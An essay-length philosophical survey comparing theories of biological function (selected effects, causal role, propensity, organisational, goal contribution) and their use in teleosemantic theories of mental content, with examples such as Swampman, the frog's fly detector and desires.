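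*Selection is Inescapable*, a reply by Fabian Hundertmark and his colleagues, argues that the selected-effects theory can give functions to new mutations. One way is to describe functions in general terms, as Millikan does. If the new enzyme descends from enzymes that selection favoured for digesting sugars, digesting sugar may already be its function.

An experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* fits this reply. Richard Lenski's laboratory has bred the bacterium since 1988, and in 2008 it reported that one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present. The key mutation changed how an existing gene was controlled. The gene's product already carried citrate into the cell when there was no oxygen, so carrying citrate was very likely its function before the mutation made it useful in the experiment.

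Some useful novelties do not modify anything that already did a similar job. A selected-effects theorist has to say, as Garson does, that the first benefits of such a novelty are lucky accidents. This is less strange when compared with a custom. The first people to shake hands were not following one, though they made the same gesture as people who now are. The enzyme's usefulness also helps to explain why its descendants exist, but not why the first one did. If the bacteria divide every half hour, its accidental benefit could become a function within a day.

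### Four theories without selection

Other theories define function without selection. Cummins published his causal-role theory in 1975. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed the propensity theory in 1987. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed the organisational theory in 2009. Boorse developed a goal-contribution theory in the 1970s, and Dong and Piccinini defend a newer version. The table shows what each theory seems to imply about Swampman's heart, the first mutant's enzyme and the heart of a man in cardiac arrest.

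| Theory | A part's function is | Swampman's heart | The new enzyme | The stopped heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | What earlier instances did that selection favoured | No function | No function, unless its ancestors did something similar | Pumping |
| Causal role | What it can contribute to a capacity of the whole system | Pumping | Digesting the sugar | No function |
| Propensity | What it is disposed to do, in the creature's natural habitat, that helps the creature to survive and reproduce | Pumping | Digesting the sugar | No function |
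| Organisational | What it does to maintain a system that in turn maintains it | Pumping | Digesting the sugar | No function, unless we compare it with other hearts |
| Goal contribution (newer version) | What parts of its type regularly contribute to an organism's goals | Pumping, if it is of the same type as human hearts | Digesting the sugar | Pumping |

Cummins's theory handles new items easily because it ignores where they came from. One of his examples is the contractile vacuole, a small sac in some single-celled organisms. Its function is to remove excess water, because that is how it helps keep the organism alive. But parts also contribute to things that are not their functions. Tugby, in *Teleology*, mentions oncogenes, genes that can cause cancer. They contribute to the body's capacity to grow tumours, but harming the body is not their function. Tugby also cites Bigelow and Pargetter's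 observation that no meteorologist would say the function of mist is to make rainbows.

The propensity theory rules out the tumours, because they don't help anyone survive. It treats a function as a disposition. Just as salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, a trait can have a function before it has done any good. Bigelow and Pargetter ask us to imagine a world much like ours that came into existence five minutes ago. They think its hearts would be for pumping blood, although nothing in it had evolved.

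According to the organisational theory, a heart has a function because it and the rest of the body keep each other going. The heart sends oxygen to the tissues, and the body nourishes the heart. Mossio and his colleagues call this mutual dependence closure. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, but they exclude it because it doesn't produce distinct parts that do different jobs. The theory has more trouble with sperm, because they do nothing to maintain the man who makes them. It also has trouble with a dead kidney whose owner lives on the other one. The dead kidney contributes nothing to the body, so it seems to have no function that it is failing to perform.

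Goal-contribution theories count contributions to reproduction as well. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini (2024) define the functions of traits as their regular contributions to biological goals such as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Lucky contributions don't count. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office, saving her life is not a function of the headache, because headaches don't regularly save people from bombs. On this account, a part malfunctions when it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Digestion that slows down during hard exercise is not malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood more.

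This is the only one of the four theories that needs no amendment to allow that a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. It allows this by assigning functions to types of part, so we need to know what makes two hearts the same type. If it's descent, Swampman's heart isn't the same type as ours. If it's structure, Swampman's heart is the same type, but a badly malformed human heart might not be.

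The theory also needs a reason to call survival a goal of a bacterium, rather than just something bacteria tend to do. Dong and Piccinini say that populations must pursue the goals on their list to continue existing. That explains why these outcomes matter to the existence of bacteria, but it comes close to relying on the history of success that the theory was meant to avoid. Tugby, who also bases functions on goals, thinks that even the water cycle may be a goal-directed system whose parts have functions, a result Millikan took care to avoid.

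### Whether malfunction brings history back

In *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Garson argues that none of the best-known rivals to selection theories avoids appealing to history. He considers the causal-role and propensity theories and Boorse's version of the goal-contribution theory. Their defenders want to distinguish functions from accidents and to allow for malfunction, and he argues that they can't do both without looking at the past.

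On Cummins's theory a function is a capacity, and a stopped heart has lost the capacity to pump. Godfrey-Smith suggested that a causal-role theorist could still say it malfunctions, because it can't do what other hearts do to keep blood moving. But if every human heart stopped at once, there would be no working hearts to compare it with, and so no malfunction, even though everyone would be dying of heart failure. Neander raised a similar objection to Boorse, who replied that what is typical of a species depends on a stretch of time longer than "a lifetime or two", and perhaps on millennia.

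Another suggestion is that a part malfunctions when it can't do what we want. Garson objects that he would prefer not to need sleep, but needing it is not a malfunction. We could also require good reason to expect the part to do what we want. But the best reason to expect a hand to grip is that hands usually do, so this requirement again relies on what is typical.

The propensity theory relies on a creature's natural habitat. Bigelow and Pargetter don't define the term, but they say that if a creature's surroundings change suddenly, its natural habitat is still the old one. If the Arctic ice melts, for example, polar bears' natural habitat remains icy for a time. Garson suspects that a natural habitat is just where a species has recently thrived. If so, Swampman's heart has no function on this theory either, because he belongs to no species that has thrived anywhere. Garson concludes that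 Swampman gives us no reason to prefer these theories to the selected effects theory.

The argument works against anyone who wants a single definition to cover both function and malfunction. Boorse can avoid it because he defines function and normal function separately. In 2002 he wrote that if someone's heart can't pump blood, pumping isn't its function. He appeals to what is typical only when he defines *normal* function, which he needs for his account of disease. On this view, Swampman's heart has a function for as long as it pumps, but there is no fact about whether it pumps normally. Millikan similarly says that no word implying normality or abnormality applies to Swampman. Garson can object that Boorse's definition of function then fails to allow for malfunction. But Boorse could reply that a theory of medicine needs to explain malfunction, though not necessarily in its definition of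 function.

A theory can need history without needing selection. Hearts could have typically pumped blood for millennia without competing with other hearts. Boorse's theory therefore still gives a function to the step in making sperm, even though that step never had a rival. Garson also grants that the propensity theory can give a function to a new mutation, such as one that protects a flour beetle from a pesticide, because flour beetles already have a natural habitat. So if his argument succeeds, it removes the disagreement about Swampman but not the one about real mutations.

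### How much of the human genome has a function

In 2012, the ENCODE consortium, a large project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA, set off a public argument among biologists by announcing that about 80 per cent of the genome was functional. Many biologists had thought that most of it was junk. In 2014, Chris Rands and his colleagues estimated that selection preserves only 8.2 per cent.

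The two figures measure different things. ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA if it showed some biochemical activity in at least one type of cell, such as being copied into RNA or having a protein attach to it. Rands and his colleagues compared our genome with those of other mammals, looking for regions that had gained or lost fewer pieces of DNA than expected by chance. Such a shortfall suggests that selection had been removing animals with these changes.

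Later estimates of the second kind are a little higher. In 2023 the Zoonomia project, which compared 240 mammal species, estimated that selection has preserved at least 10.7 per cent of our genome. In 2017 Dan Graur estimated the functional share from the number of harmful mutations a population can survive. If more of our DNA is functional, more new mutations are harmful, and each couple must have more children to make up for the losses. He concluded that the functional share cannot exceed 25 per cent and is probably much lower, though other geneticists dispute his assumptions.

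We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much of the gap is conceptual. The gap between 80 and 8 per cent is 72 percentage points, and raising the lower figure from 8.2 to 10.7 per cent closes fewer than 3 of them. If the true figure were as high as Graur's limit of 25 per cent, a gap of 55 points would remain, about three-quarters of the original. Better data on selection would therefore not make the two figures agree.

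The 8 per cent figure, however, may understate the share of the genome with selected-effects functions, and the 80 per cent figure may overstate the share with causal roles. Comparisons between species can miss DNA that selection has favoured only recently, or spacers whose length matters but whose sequence doesn't. Biochemical activity is not enough for a causal role in Cummins's sense. Much of ENCODE's total was DNA that cells copy into RNA, about 62 per cent of the genome, but some of that RNA may do nothing. To show that a stretch of DNA has a causal role, researchers would have to find a capacity of the cell that it contributes to, perhaps by deleting it and seeing what changes. ENCODE's figure is closest to Garson's minimal sense of function, in which any activity counts as a function.

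Some critics accused the consortium of using "function" too loosely, and others of confusing causal roles with selected effects. As Garson reports, scientists from the project replied in 2014 that both notions have important but distinct roles in molecular biology. That is reasonable, but it doesn't defend the headline well, because people who call most of our DNA junk have never denied that cells do things with it.

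### More than one kind of function

The scientists' reply is a version of pluralism, the view that biologists use "function" in more than one legitimate sense. Many philosophers, including Millikan and Neander, accept some form of it. In the most common form, selected effects explain why a trait is there, and causal roles explain how a system works.

Some pluralists use the selected-effects sense of "function" for the study of evolution and the causal-role sense for physiology or neuroscience. Garson calls this between-discipline pluralism and rejects it because antibodies and synapses also undergo selection, so immunologists and neuroscientists have selected effects to study too. He recommends within-discipline pluralism, which looks for both senses in every field. Davini also argues for this view in *Function Pluralism in Biology*.

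Research on animal markings supports them. In 2015 Kathleen Prudic and her colleagues studied the function of the eyespots on butterfly wings. Unlike Caro's team with the zebras, they wanted only to show how the eyespots now help the butterflies survive, by drawing attacks away from vital organs. So we can't tell which sense of "function" researchers mean just from knowing that they study markings.

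Pluralism greatly weakens the Swampman objection about his heart, because it allows that the heart has the causal role of pumping blood but no selected effects. It helps less with his thoughts, because a teleosemanticist who says that content depends on functions has to say which kind of function. If the answer is selected effects, Swampman still has no beliefs.

The philosopher Marc Artiga instead treats selected effects as the paradigm case of function, not as its definition, so other things can count as functions if they are similar enough. Artiga compares cases by how much the trait has varied, how reliably animals inherit it, and how much it adds to the fitness of a larger system. On scales from 0 to 1, a heart scores close to 1 on all three. The sperm-making step that never had a rival scores 0 for variation, and a synapse scores 0 for inheritance because it has no offspring. Artiga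 therefore treats cases like Buller's and Garson's as marginal.

Artiga denies that functions are identical to selected effects, because the two overlap only partly. For example, disabling sperm is a clear selected effect of the segregation distorter, but at best a marginal function, because it harms the fly.

Swampman's heart is even further from the paradigm. It has no rivals or ancestors, and resembles a paradigm case only in being useful to its body. On Artiga's view, disagreement about whether it has a function is therefore unsurprising, and there may be no fact about who is right. This doesn't matter much to biologists, who will never have to study such a heart. It is more of a problem for a theory of content, because real mental states may also depend on marginal functions, and a defender of the theory would have to decide whether those states are about anything.

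## How selected functions are used to explain mental content

Suppose Joan sees a small fox at dusk and believes that there is a cat in the garden. Her belief is false because its content is that there is a cat in the garden, and there isn't one. Teleosemantic theories use functions to explain why the belief has that content and not another.

On the simplest theory, a mental state is about whatever causes it, much as smoke is a sign of fire. On the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the crude causal theory, a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. If Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat, a fox caused her belief, so on this theory it can mean at most "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. Every other mistake also becomes a true belief, because whatever causes it becomes part of what she believes.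 Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

Talking about correlation instead of causes doesn't help. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who at first reaches left for things on the right. Each position of an object still produces its own visual state, so the wearer's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. If representing were only a matter of carrying information, nothing would make these states wrong.

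Dretske held that a state indicates a cat only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, there is certain to be a cat, so nothing can indicate a cat that isn't there. In 1986 he therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state can have that function and fail to perform it, just as a diseased kidney can fail to filter blood.

However, Dretske's own example shows that we must describe a function correctly to tell whether a mistake has occurred. Some marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down to oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they may follow it up into oxygen and die. This looks like what Dretske called "nature's way of making a mistake", but it is a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud. If their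 function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Their history seems to fit both descriptions, because they indicated the mud *by* indicating the field.

Dretske replied that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has states with definite contents. There would then be no fixed list of nearby signs, such as magnetic fields, that the state could be about instead. But this seems to imply that perceptual systems that work from birth can never be wrong. He later stopped requiring this kind of learning for representation in general.

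### The frog and the pellet

Most of the debate uses frogs as the example. When something small, dark and moving crosses a frog's field of view, its visual system goes into a certain state and the frog shoots out its tongue. It usually catches a fly, but it also snaps at a pellet if an experimenter flicks one past.

Whether the frog has misrepresented the pellet depends on what the state means. The table compares three candidate meanings, assuming the beetle is small, dark and moving. Healthy frogs don't snap at an experimenter's hand, but frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus do.

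| Possible content | A fly | An edible beetle | A pellet | A hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fly | True | False | False | False |
| There is food | True | True | False | False |
| There is something small, dark and moving | True | True | True | False |

Every candidate content leaves room for error, so we can't use the possibility of misrepresentation to decide which is right. The main theories give different answers because they are based on different parts of the frog. Millikan calls the visual system the *producer* of the state and the mechanism that controls the tongue its *consumer*.

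### What the visual system was selected to respond to

Neander (2017), in *A Mark of the Mental*, proposes a producer-based theory of sensory and perceptual states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, leaving aside a further requirement about similarity, a state R represents C if

(a) selection favoured the sensory system for producing R in response to C, and

(b) if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to something nearer, selection did so because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, not the other way round.

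In Neander's sense, a system responds to something if that thing causes the system to do something. An object's size, darkness and movement can affect what a frog's visual system does, but its nutritional value can't, since a pellet that looks just like a fly has exactly the same effect. Selection can only favour a system for a sensitivity it has, so it never favoured the frog's visual system for responding to food. Condition (a) therefore gives the content "something small, dark and moving".

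Condition (b) is there because light from the fly also causes the state. Frogs respond to the light as a way of responding to the object, not the other way round, so the state is about the object. Dretske's original theory has no equivalent of (b), and leaves us with the same choice of descriptions for the frog as for the bacteria.

### What the tongue needs

Millikan explains the content of a state by the function of its consumer, the mechanism that uses the state, and by how earlier consumers performed that function. For example, the mechanism that controls a frog's tongue has the function of getting food into the frog. In the past, it did this by snapping when the visual system was in the relevant state and there was food in front of the frog. So the state means that there is food there. It doesn't represent light, because snapping when there was light but no food didn't feed the frog.

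Her theory also covers signals whose meaning varies with place and time. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps only if there is danger at that place and time, so a slap at one pond in the morning means danger at that pond in the morning. The same rule gives the content of any other slap, even one in a place where no beaver has slapped before.

Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a similar account. If a consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition that ensures that B leads to E. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They look up when they hear the eagle call, which is the right response if there is an eagle. The call therefore means "eagle", even if monkeys often make it in response to clouds and aeroplanes.

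Nearly all such calls could be false. Suppose that looking up reduces a monkey's fitness by 1 unit, but prevents a loss of 500 units when there is an eagle. Looking up then increases expected fitness whenever the chance of an eagle is above 1 in 500. If most calls came when the chance was only just above that, more than 99 per cent of those calls would be false alarms. Papineau doesn't claim that vervets are this cautious, but he uses a similar case to show that a signal needn't mean what usually causes it. The call exists because it helped the monkeys, which it did only on the rare occasions when there was an eagle.

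A false state can also lead to success by luck. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream is dry, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. Its thirst mechanism has performed its function of getting the monkey to water, but the belief hasn't performed its own, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Papineau therefore looks for the function specific to a part, not just any benefit that follows.

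### Shea's task functions

Dividing an animal into producers and consumers works well for frogs, but many parts of a brain both send and receive signals. Shea's 2018 theory doesn't need the division. He asks what the whole system achieves and how its internal states help it do so.

Shea relies on what he calls task functions. A system has the task function of producing an outcome if it produces the outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different conditions, and if something has stabilised this behaviour. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes does so robustly, though only just, while a plant that responds only to temperature does not. Natural selection or individual learning can stabilise the behaviour, as can the outcome's contribution to keeping the system itself in existence. Shea also allows task functions that come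 from a designer.

The system also has to achieve the outcome using internal states that are usefully related to the world. Often the states correlate with things outside the system. In other cases, relations among the states correspond to relations among external things, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground.

Shea accepts contributions to persistence as a basis for functions, but his theory doesn't imply that rocks that last longer because they are hard represent anything, since a rock doesn't resist the sea by using internal states that track the waves. The theory may still attribute representations too widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems to imply that many plants and bacteria have them.

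### Several kinds of indeterminacy

If the frog's state has only one meaning, Neander and Millikan can't both be right about what it is, and the frog's history may not support one answer over the other. Critics call this the indeterminacy problem, but the name covers several problems, and a theory can solve one without solving the others.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga uses the term *horizontal* for indeterminacy about which item along a causal path a state represents. The fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern leads to the frog's state. The state could be about the fly, the light or the pattern. Dretske's bacteria raise the same problem.

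Indeterminacy is *vertical* when the candidate contents are different properties of one thing. The fly in front of the frog is small, dark, nutritious and a fly. Fodor imagines a place where all flies are small dark moving things and vice versa, and says that snapping at flies there is just as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. This repeats his argument about correlated effects, and the usual reply is that only some of these properties made a difference to the frog's success.

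But that reply leaves a harder version of the vertical problem, because several of the properties made a difference. The frog's detector helped through a chain of effects, just as the zebra's stripes kept flies from landing and so prevented bites and disease. The detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them and so fed it. Both "small, dark and moving" and "food" are part of the explanation of how the detector helped, even though many small dark things aren't food.

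One could say that the state means everything in the story, as Nicholas Agar did in suggesting "small, dark, moving food". But a content can be definite and still implausible. Neander pointed out that a theory on which every mental state means "today is Tuesday" would have no problem with indeterminacy. Bergman (2021) also distinguishes theories that give states implausible contents from those that fail to give them definite ones.

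### How well Neander's solution works

Neander solves the vertical problem by asking which properties can cause the state. The answer does not depend on how we choose to describe the frog's history, and it fits the way scientists study vision. They generally think that a visual system represents the surface features of things before anything deeper about them, if it represents anything deeper at all. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes an empirical test for theories of content, to replace the usual appeal to intuitions about frogs. Neander's theory does well on that test, and Millikan's seems to do badly, because it implies that the frog's visual system represents food without first representing anything about how food looks.

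An imaginary case by Paul Pietroski also favours Neander. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that there are no snorf around. But these kimu would run eagerly towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf, so it is much more natural to say that they see something red.

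Millikan accepts the conclusion about the kimu. She asks how an animal could ever represent food as food if only causes count toward content, since nobody can see nutritional value. Neander can reply that perhaps frogs don't represent food as food. On that view, the frog sees the pellet correctly but gets no meal from it. This is plausible for frogs, but animals with more complicated minds presumably do represent some things as food, and Neander's theory of perception doesn't explain how.

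Some also doubt that causes are the right test even for perception. Todd Ganson objects that animals judge distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but have no causal connection with it. If so, a perceptual state can represent a distance that did not help cause it. Others doubt that condition (b) fits with the rest of the theory, because it appeals to the purpose of responding to something as well as to the response.

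### How well Millikan's solution works

Millikan's theory handles the horizontal problem well, but it may include too much in the content. The frog's snapping also depended on oxygen and gravity, for example. Several philosophers say Millikan can exclude these by counting only conditions specific to the state. Gravity isn't specific in this way, because it is present whether or not the frog's visual system has detected anything.

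This doesn't exclude conditions that vary from fly to fly. Snapping at an infected fly does the frog no good, and neither does snapping at a healthy one while a crow stands nearby. So the state seems to mean "there is uninfected food with no crow near it". Millikan replies that a producer can't have the function of mapping its states onto such conditions unless it is sensitive to some sign of them. The frog can see some sign that there is food, but no sign of whether a fly is infected.

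This reply is reasonable, but it brings her closer to Neander. Under it, what the producer can detect helps determine the content, so it is harder to say that the consumer's needs alone determine it. Some writers interpret her theory as saying that only the consumer matters, but she rejects that interpretation.

Artiga thinks the vertical problem remains in any case. Millikan looks for the least detailed explanation of how the consumer performed its function in the past. But a good explanation of how the tongue fed the frog might mention that the tongue's target was nutritious, small enough to swallow, or a fly. None of these is a background condition like gravity, and Artiga sees no principled reason to prefer one over the others.

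### Artiga's solution

Artiga adds a step to Millikan's theory. After using the theory to collect the properties that explain the consumer's success, he chooses the one that best explains why the others occur together.

Artiga's main example is a group of neurons in dragonflies that fire when a small target crosses the right part of the visual field. The dragonfly chases the target and catches it about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose for now that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. Their targets have all been mosquitoes, and they have also been small, winged, nutritious and not poisonous. Being a mosquito explains the other four properties, because of how mosquitoes develop. Being small doesn't explain why something has wings or is good to eat. On Artiga's theory, the neurons therefore represent mosquitoes.

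This works well for the water that honeybees collect to cool their hives. Several properties of water matter to the bees, including that it is liquid and cools the hive as it evaporates. Water has all of these properties because it is H2O. The bees' state therefore represents water, which is also what biologists say the bees are looking for.

A problem arises when Artiga drops the assumption about mosquitoes, because dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains why some of their targets were small and nutritious, but not why others were mosquitoes. He accepts that the state then means "there is a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", and so on, and says "there is a bug" is approximately right.

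Appealing to functions was supposed to make lists like this one unnecessary, and the list also gives a strange result for new prey. Suppose an insect arrives from another continent, and dragonflies catch it and thrive on it. None of their ancestors ate it, so it isn't on the list, which implies that a dragonfly chasing it misrepresents it. On Millikan's theory, the dragonfly represents it correctly, because it has found food. Her answer seems better, since it explains why the chase benefits the dragonfly. Reading "bug" broadly would put the insect on the list, but as Artiga himself points out, being a bug doesn't explain why a thing has wings.

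It is also unclear why the content should be whichever property explains the others. Artiga says that we attribute contents to explain things, and that the property he selects helps make sense of an animal's behaviour as a whole. But that mosquitoes develop wings is a fact about mosquitoes, not about the dragonfly that hunts them. The dragonfly would chase its targets in the same way, and benefit as much, if those insects' properties went together for a different reason.

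Some philosophers accept that the frog's state has no single precise content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergman argues that this indeterminacy is mild, more like vagueness, and that there are good reasons to think it doesn't spread to human beliefs. The indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers have never agreed about the frog. This seems a sensible view of an animal with one signal that leads to one action. "Small, dark and moving" describes what a frog can distinguish, and "food" explains why snapping is worthwhile. Both are objective facts about frogs, and perhaps nothing in the frog makes one of them, rather than the other, the content.

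### Hutto and Myin's objection

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think selected functions cannot explain mental content. They agree that selection can direct an animal's states at things in the world, and that these states can fail to do what selection favoured them for, but they deny that such states have content. They hold that the frog's state guides its tongue to flies without representing anything about flies, and that only creatures with certain social practices have states that represent how things are.

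Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, find two requirements in this objection. States with content must be capable of being true or false, and they must represent things in a particular way, so that two states can represent the same thing differently. Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics meets the first requirement and doesn't have to meet the second.

The objection about truth assumes that teleosemantics just adds functions to correlations. The number of rings in a tree's trunk correlates with its age, but rings aren't true or false, and it may seem that giving them a function wouldn't make them so. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan uses a different relation. Selection shaped the honeybee's dance and the other bees' response to it together, so there is a place where nectar is *supposed* to be when a bee dances at a certain angle. The dance is true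 if nectar is there and false if it isn't, and in either case it explains why the bees do or don't find nectar. A dance can also be true by accident, if the dancer makes an error but there happens to be nectar in the direction she indicates.

Critics of teleosemantics who insist that this isn't real truth should say what is missing. John Haugeland tries to, using an imaginary species of bird. Most of the poisonous butterflies where it lives are yellow, and the birds have evolved to reject yellow ones. Because of a limitation in their visual system, they also reject a harmless butterfly with red and green stripes. Haugeland says we can't call this a mistake, because every normal bird does it and biology has no standard by which a whole species could be wrong.

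Mann and Pain answer that whatever Haugeland thinks is missing might also depend on functions. A more direct answer is that rejecting yellow butterflies saved the birds' ancestors from poison, while rejecting striped ones never helped them. Selection therefore favoured the detector because it responded to yellow, or to poisonous butterflies, and not because it responded to stripes. On either description, every bird in the species is wrong about the striped butterfly.

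The requirement about ways of representing comes from a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. In Mann and Pain's version, Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Then he hears from the grocer that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and he is very upset. Twain and Clemens are the same man, so both beliefs are about the same death. If content depends only on what would make a belief true, the two beliefs have the same content, and it is hard to see why only one of them upsets him.

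Many philosophers conclude that the beliefs represent the man in different ways, and that these ways are part of the beliefs' content. Millikan explains the difference without adding anything to the content. Fred has two separate mental structures, which she calls *unicepts*, for keeping track of the same man. The name "Twain" activates one, and the sight of Fred's neighbour activates the other. Fred's affection for Clemens is connected only with the second, so only a belief that uses it upsets him.

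If this explanation works, Hutto and Myin can't demand that a theory of content explain the difference between Fred's beliefs. They could still refuse to call a frog's signals "true", since they accept much the same account of how those signals work. Mann and Pain worry that this part of the disagreement may be only about words.

In a related objection, Tyler Burge argues that teleosemantic theories attribute representations to bacteria and plants, where they explain nothing that biology couldn't explain without them. One reply, which Peter Schulte suggests, is that a producer of representations needs more than a function and must also be able to keep track of a feature while the signals it receives change. Human vision does this when a friend walks away and seems to stay the same size, although the image on the retina shrinks. This requirement would exclude bacteria that follow a magnetic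 field.

### From frogs to beliefs about quarks

Even if teleosemantics is right about frogs, it may not tell us much about Joan's belief that there is a cat. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, describes the scope of Neander's theory as low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts, which leaves out beliefs like Joan's. The theory couldn't simply be extended to all thoughts, because some are about things that can't cause them, such as tomorrow.

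Papineau's theory was about beliefs from the start. In his earlier work, he says that a desire's function determines its content, and that a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If a man wants food and a certain belief makes him look in the fridge, the content of that belief is that there is food in the fridge.

But he also has to believe that the fridge is in the kitchen, and no action depends on one belief alone. Papineau therefore applies the rule to sets of beliefs and then compares them. The belief about where the fridge is also helps the man to fetch ice or clean the shelves, so we can look for what it contributes in each case. True beliefs still don't guarantee success, which remains a problem. The man needs oxygen in the kitchen to reach the fridge, even if he has no beliefs about it.

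Some beliefs may also be useful *because* they are false. Suppose selection favoured a tendency to overestimate one's own strength because confident people scared off their rivals. The resulting beliefs would serve their function best when they were false. Papineau allows that there are arguably a few such cases. Rare exceptions would not matter much, but a defender of the theory can't claim that a belief's function is always to fit behaviour to the facts.

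Most human beliefs are too new for selection to have favoured them individually. To use Papineau's example, nobody's ancestors benefited from believing that Saturn has forty-five moons. The usual answer is that beliefs are built from concepts, which people can combine in new ways, so a theory needs to explain only the concepts. Millikan thinks evolution has given us mechanisms for learning to recognise certain sorts of thing, such as individual faces and animal species. When Joan learns to recognise cats, a mechanism that selection favoured for tracking species acquires the function of tracking cats. Her concept is then about cats, even if she sometimes applies it to a fox.

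This is a promising account of concepts of cats and neighbours, which people meet repeatedly and need to recognise. It is much less clear how it applies to virtue, democracy or quarks. Quarks are particularly awkward because they are in everything, so our ancestors never did better when quarks were present than when they were absent. A physicist might still acquire the concept through learning, since what quarks do can affect how an experiment turns out. But she learns about quarks through instruments, mathematics and what other physicists tell her, so a theory would first have to explain the contents of the other concepts involved. No teleosemantic theory has yet done this, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no other naturalistic theory has either.

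## From having a function to having a goal

On Papineau's theory, the content of a man's belief about the fridge depends on what would satisfy his desire for food, so the desire must get its content first. Desires also provide the most familiar examples of goals, which are outcomes by which we can judge whether the activity of a whole system succeeds. A hungry man's heart and stomach have functions but don't pursue anything, while the man himself is trying to get food, and a theory based on selection has to explain this difference.

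### What a desire is for

In a 1993 chapter, *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau says that a desire is for the result it has the function of producing. Evolution or learning favoured the desire, or the ability to form it, because it led to that result. He can't say that a desire is for whatever it causes, because a desire for ice cream may cause a stomach ache without being a desire for one.

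Millikan (1995) gives a similar account in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starting with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be instructions for what to buy or a record of what somebody has bought. If the list doesn't match the contents of the bag, the mistake is in the bag in the first case and in the list in the second. A desire is like the first kind of list. Its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it, so that they bring about what it represents.

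Perhaps most desires never come true. This is no objection to the theory, because most sperm also fail to perform their function.

New desires are harder to explain. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, which can't have helped any of his ancestors. Millikan answers that the desire has a derived function, which it gets from the systems that form and use desires. Those systems have the function of producing desires that would benefit the person if fulfilled, and then of getting them fulfilled. Similarly, when a chameleon's skin turns a new colour, that colour gets its function from the system that produces it.

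It is harder to believe that a desire to square the circle has the function of getting the circle squared, since this is impossible and no mechanism has ever helped anyone do it. Papineau could give the same answer as for beliefs about Saturn's moons, that the desire combines concepts that have more ordinary uses. But nobody has worked this answer out in detail, and it would mean that function fixes the contents of many desires only indirectly.

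### Why every desire is not a desire for children

In *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, Kingsbury uses an example of Papineau's to explain a more general problem. A desire to eat something sweet has the function of getting a person to do so, but it also has the functions of getting sugar into the body, raising metabolic activity and, eventually, helping the person pass on genes. Selection favoured the desire because of this whole series of effects. If a desire is for what it has the function of producing, every desire that evolution favoured seems to be, at least in part, a desire for offspring.

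In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau replies with an idea from Neander. The lungs help get oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles run short, the heart may be at fault. If the blood in the lungs doesn't take up oxygen, the lungs themselves have failed, so putting oxygen into the blood is the function specific to the lungs. Similarly, if sex doesn't lead to conception, the reproductive organs may be at fault, but if there is no sex, the desire for sex has failed to perform its own specific function. Papineau concludes that the desire is for sex and not for conception.

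This doesn't quite work, because a man alone on an island may want sex and never have it, though there is nothing wrong with his desire. By itself, the desire only influences his decisions, and every desire does that. Papineau can't add that it makes the man choose whatever he believes will lead to sex. That would use the contents of beliefs to explain what desires are for, and Papineau already explains what beliefs are about by the desires they help to satisfy. He makes the same objection to theories that explain truth and satisfaction only by each other, which he compares to a single equation with two unknowns.

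A better place to stop might be the last result the person's own mind can register. A man's brain can't register whether anyone has conceived, but it can register that he has had sex, and his desire then fades for a while. This might stop too early, though, since his brain most directly registers a sensation.

It is much easier to explain why evolution gave us desires for food, warmth and sex instead of a single desire for descendants. Papineau imagines "super-rational" creatures that want only to pass on their genes and work out the best way to do so in each situation. People who keep eating chocolate after learning that it is bad for them are not super-rational. Our ancestors couldn't have worked out how best to pass on their genes, but they could work out how to get food, and those who got it usually left more descendants.

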